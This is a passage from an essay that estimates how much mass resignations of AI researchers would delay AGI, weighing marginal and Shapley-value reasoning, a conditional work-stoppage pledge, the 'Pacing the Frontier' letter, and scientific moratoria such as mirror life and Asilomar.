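When the first few researchers leave, their colleagues take over their chips and run experiments that are nearly as good. Once half the field has left, the remaining researchers have already used their better ideas and have little time to develop more. One further departure then delays AGI by about two hours, rising to more than nine hours once 90 per cent have left.

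Even so, 82 per cent of researchers would have to leave to delay AGI by one year, and 97 per cent to delay it by two. These figures assume that new chips keep arriving however many researchers leave, and that chips account for half of all progress.

That five-month estimate probably understates the delay from mass departures, because investors might pay for fewer chips if half the field resigned. If the growth of computing power also slowed by 19 per cent, the delay would be eleven months. The elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips (σ) hardly affects the result when one person leaves, but it matters here. Losing half the researchers delays AGI by 13 months if people and chips are close to useless without each other (σ of 0.1), and by about four months if they are easy substitutes (σ of 2.58).

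AI workers could shorten the delay. If they already supply 80 per cent of effective research labour and can do everything human researchers do, then when half the humans leave, total labour falls by only a tenth and the delay drops from five months to 23 days.

Replacement works less well as more people leave. Suppose 500 people outside the field could do the work 80 per cent as well as the average researcher. If ten researchers leave, the labs can replace them all and avoid 80 per cent of the delay. If 2,500 leave, the labs can replace only 500 and avoid 16 per cent. Rediscovery also becomes less likely, because the people most likely to find a leaver's missing ideas may have left too.

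### Whether one person should count only the marginal effect

A researcher who is thinking of resigning doesn't control whether 2,500 others do the same. If the others stay, the resignation delays AGI by an hour, and many people conclude that such a short delay isn't worth considering. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against this kind of reasoning in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on mistakes in moral arithmetic.

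One mistake is to ignore a tiny effect even when it falls on a huge number of people. Suppose a year's delay would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. An hour's delay would then lower it by about one in 880,000. With eight billion people alive, that would save about 9,000 lives in expectation.

The one percentage point is only an illustration, and the same arithmetic applies to the harms of delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to cure most major diseases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 7,000 people die every hour. If AGI would quickly prevent a tenth of those deaths, an hour's delay would mean about 700 more deaths. Parfit's argument is therefore a reason to take an hour's delay seriously, but it doesn't show whether the delay does good or harm.

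Parfit also discusses effects that people produce together. If two gunmen shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed, neither gunman makes a difference given what the other does. Yet the victim is dead, and somebody must have acted wrongly. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the harm would have happened without it.

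This applies better to AI labs than to their staff. If three labs would all reach AGI in the same week, none can delay it by stopping alone, though all three together could delay it by months or years. A single researcher who withdraws does make a difference, and the only question is how to count it.

One alternative to the marginal effect is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint result among the people who produce it. For every order in which they could join or leave, it works out how much each person changes the result at their turn, then averages that person's changes across all the orders.

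Suppose three engineers look after a lab's training system. Ana can run it alone, but Ben and Carla can only run it together. If the system stops, the lab loses twelve weeks.

| Order of leaving | Whose departure stops the system |
|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | Ben |
| Ana, Carla, Ben | Carla |
| Ben, Ana, Carla | Ana |
| Ben, Carla, Ana | Ana |
| Carla, Ana, Ben | Ana |
| Carla, Ben, Ana | Ana |

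If only Ana, Ben or Carla leaves and the other two stay, the system keeps running, so each has a marginal effect of zero. But Ana's departure stops it in four of the six orders in which the three could leave, which gives her a Shapley value of eight weeks. Ben and Carla get two weeks each, and the three values add up to the full twelve weeks.

The same method implies that if all 5,000 researchers left, algorithmic progress would stop and AGI would take eight years instead of four. Dividing that four-year delay equally attributes seven hours to each researcher, nearly seven times the marginal effect. This is still far less than a week, so changing how the total is divided is not enough on its own to show that an average resignation matters a great deal.

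Shapley values are a reasonable way to share out credit or blame, but they are a poor guide to what will happen if Ana resigns tomorrow and the others stay, since nothing will change. Parfit himself warned against deciding by shares. In one of his examples, four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person would take your place on the platform. Your share of the miners would be 25, which is more than ten, so deciding by shares favors the platform. But if you choose it, the ten other people die, and the miners would have been saved without you.

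For someone deciding whether to leave, it makes more sense to keep the marginal effect and include everyone whose behaviour the decision changes. If one resignation leads on average to two more, it delays AGI by three hours. A one in 50 chance of prompting 500 people to leave adds about 11 hours to the expected delay. A junior researcher who leaves quietly has almost no such influence, while a respected team leader could have a lot.

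### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Under some decision theories, people should also consider the decisions of others whom they can't influence. Two people who have the same information and reason in the same way will reach the same decision, even if they never meet. On this view, a researcher deciding whether to leave should expect everyone who reasons about the question in the same way to make the same choice, and should therefore choose the policy that would be best for the whole group.

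If 1,000 of the 5,000 researchers reason alike, the choice is between no delay and a delay of about seven weeks. But the downside grows too, because the labs would lose 1,000 cautious employees.

The group is also hard to define. Many colleagues stay because they think the danger is small, and their decision doesn't depend on the reasoning that leads a worried researcher to leave. Even among worried researchers, one may have a family to support and another a job offer from a safety institute. The group whose decisions would actually match could be a few dozen people, in which case their withdrawal would delay AGI by a day or two.

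In the footnotes to his post about joining Anthropic, Carlsmith discusses a version of this argument that applies to the company rather than to its staff. If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, one could argue that Anthropic should shut down, because that is the policy it wants every lab to follow. Carlsmith replies that some competitors would "charge ahead regardless" of what anyone else did. Their choices aren't linked to Anthropic's in the way the argument requires, so Anthropic can't choose for them.

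This is a good reply to the claim that one company's choice settles everyone's, but it doesn't show that each company decides independently of all the others. If two of the leading labs reason alike, each should consider what would happen if both stopped. AGI would then arrive when the first lab outside the pair could build it. Carlsmith accepts that a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race even if no other lab does.

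Carlsmith has since questioned whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), he described two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if the other country does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly.

Suppose you value a surviving world at 1 if you lead it, 0.5 if your rival leads it and 0.75 if you share the lead, and you value extinction at 0. If you both rush, you each have an even chance of finishing first. The table gives your expected value.

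| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, rushing would be better for you whatever your rival did, but here it is better only if your rival rushes. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for hares if they don't trust each other to turn up. Carlsmith thinks it gives more reason for hope, because a country that expects restraint from its rival has a selfish reason to show restraint too. But two countries that expect each other to rush can both end up rushing for that reason.

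The result depends on how much you value a shared world. If it is worth less than about 0.56 to you, you do better by rushing even when your rival holds back, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt. Carlsmith also grants that a leader who doesn't believe in the danger will rush regardless. The calculation is about countries, but many researchers at AI labs also seem to be in a stag hunt. They would stop if enough others did, but see little point in stopping alone.

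### A pledge that depends on others

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposed that each researcher promise to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab made the same promise. They could take unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. The proposer left K and N open and planned to survey lab employees first on whether any version would attract them.

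The pledge would bind signers only if enough others signed, so nobody would give up a salary to delay AGI by an hour while everyone else kept working. A website would check each person's employer, keep the names secret until the pledge took effect, and publish only the number of signatures from each lab, without naming the labs. People could watch the numbers rise and prepare.

The direct delay would be small unless nearly everyone took part. If N were 100 and the pledge covered the seven labs the proposer had in mind, 700 people would stop. If they were average researchers in a field of 5,000 and stayed away for six months, AGI would come about four days later. If half the field stopped for six months, the delay would be 17 days. Even if every researcher in the world did, the delay would be three months, because labs would keep adding chips.

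The proposer hoped the pledge would also put pressure on governments, and this may be the better argument for it. The willingness of hundreds of researchers to risk their jobs would be stronger evidence of danger than another open letter. The proposer thought even a failed pledge could be useful, since it would suggest that the industry can't regulate itself.

There are several practical obstacles:

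- Many researchers at American labs are foreign. The proposal cites a finding that about two-thirds of top AI talent in the United States studied elsewhere. People on H-1B visas who lose their jobs have 60 days to find another sponsor.
- A lab might punish those who sign. The proposer could find no risk-free way to confirm that somebody works at a lab without the employer finding out.
- Employees of Chinese labs could face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. The list of seven labs includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, so if too few of their staff signed, the pledge would never take effect, however many people signed at OpenAI.

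The last obstacle looks the most serious. It arises partly because the pledge requires N signatures from every lab, which gives the most reluctant workforce a veto. Dropping the Chinese labs would make the pledge far easier to trigger, but might put off Western researchers who fear losing to China. One commenter thought a one-year pause would need people from xAI to join, because second-tier labs were only a few months behind.

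Fear of retaliation is reasonable. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", and the three accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). But a company can't easily dismiss several hundred people. Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI's rebellion phase*, report that a small group of elite researchers has repeatedly clashed with company strategy, and that any deal on AI will have to "pass muster" with the labs' top scientists. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff helped bring back Sam Altman by jointly threatening to leave, and they didn't have to carry out the threat.

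### "Pacing the Frontier"

More than a thousand people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which appeared on 28 July, two months after the proposal, but they promised much less than the proposal called for. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They fear that once AI does most AI research, it will improve faster than anyone can understand or control.

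The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some signatories went further. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

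The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by 2 August (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording (Axios). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir 2026), a copy of the first day's list, lists 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. It includes Carlsmith and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September.

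Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names from the public. They may have had many reasons, but if nearly a quarter of signatories stayed anonymous on a letter that two of the main employers endorsed, far fewer people would sign a pledge to stop work.

Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a count showing that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of the staff at Google's AI division signed the letter, or about 4 per cent overall. If 4 per cent of capabilities researchers left for good, AGI would come about nine days later. The signatories may make up a larger share of researchers than of all staff, and Zvi notes that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people signed. If all the signatories were capabilities researchers in a field of 5,000, they would make up about a quarter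 of it, and their departure would delay AGI by two months.

Nobody who signed the letter offered to leave. According to the letter, every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote in a comment, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at the different labs, in America and China, could see that the others wanted to slow down too. If the race is a stag hunt, Klingner has a point, and the letter could change what labs do just by showing each lab what the others' staff believe.

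The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was unimpressed and wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Other critics suspected that the big labs wanted rules to keep out smaller competitors. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Zvi also quotes, thought the letter played down the danger. He objected that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as badly as experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close it at once.

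Sinofsky's criticism is fair when applied to the executives, but less so for everyone else. Amodei has the authority to slow Anthropic down, whereas an engineer who signed can only resign, which delays AGI by about an hour. Even if stopping alone would gain little time, a chief executive has options short of shutting down the company. For example, Amodei could have publicly promised that Anthropic would stop if OpenAI and Google did, a company version of the conditional pledge.

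In September Amodei took a small step in that direction with an essay in which he says AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. His plan has three parts. Anthropic commits on its own to the first, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third is for governments to reach a global agreement. Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting training, and he thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. By the arithmetic of the example, between 82 and 97 per cent of researchers would have to leave to gain that much time, so he has good reason to look to governments and agreements between companies instead.

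Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agrees that racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree among themselves immediately on how to pace development (New York State Assembly, 2026).

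After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. This gives the companies a better excuse for not pausing together than competitive pressure does, but no antitrust law stops a lab from slowing down by itself.

The economist Christian Catalini raised the familiar objection that China wouldn't wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese labs would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Chinese labs probably would slow down, but it is unclear how much of China's progress depends on American work. Another problem is that nobody has settled what pacing would involve. Leicht (2026) complained in November, in *Putting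 Pacing Into Practice*, that it is very easy to favour pacing and much harder to defend any particular mechanism.

### When scientists have agreed to stop

The conditional pledge was partly inspired by biologists who gave up trying to make mirror life because the work frightened them. The molecules in living things have a particular handedness, as gloves do, and a mirror bacterium would be made of their mirror images. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check could not infect it. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should make such a bacterium without strong evidence that it would be safe.

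The moratorium has held, but it hasn't faced a hard test. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. Few laboratories could have attempted it, no company's revenue depended on it, and the scientists who gave it up could turn to other work in the same field. They also knew what they were giving up, whereas AI researchers disagree about what counts as capabilities research.

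An earlier case came closer to stopping work that people could already do. In 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers around the world complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where attendees agreed on safety rules and let most of the work resume. The pause lasted less than a year, and those who complied had reason to expect it would end soon. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want to make roughly this kind of limited delay possible, so that somebody can work out the precautions.

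One person can break an agreement of this kind. Scientists had widely agreed not to start pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, but in 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in China, announced that he had done so and that twin girls had been born. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and the consensus survived. A lone AI researcher would find it harder to defy a moratorium, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. But a lab could defy one, and would gain far more from being first than He did.

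Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks people give up on slowing AI too easily. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she says the first guess about whether to try should be a strong "probably". She objects that people dismiss coordination as hopeless while planning to build a machine that could remake the world. Her examples of technologies that societies have held back include nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified food and geoengineering. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A for decades, even though the bacterium kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

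*The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* makes a similar case and adds that historians probably undercount such decisions, because undeployed technologies are hard to study. It doesn't claim that holding back AGI would be easy or wise.

These examples are good evidence that some profitable or powerful technologies arrive later than they could, but weaker evidence that researchers can delay one by refusing to work on it. In Grace's cases, regulators, courts and hostile voters caused most of the delay, and they could bind people who disagreed. The biologists of 1974 and 2024 held work back without that power at first, but nearly everyone who could do the work agreed with them.
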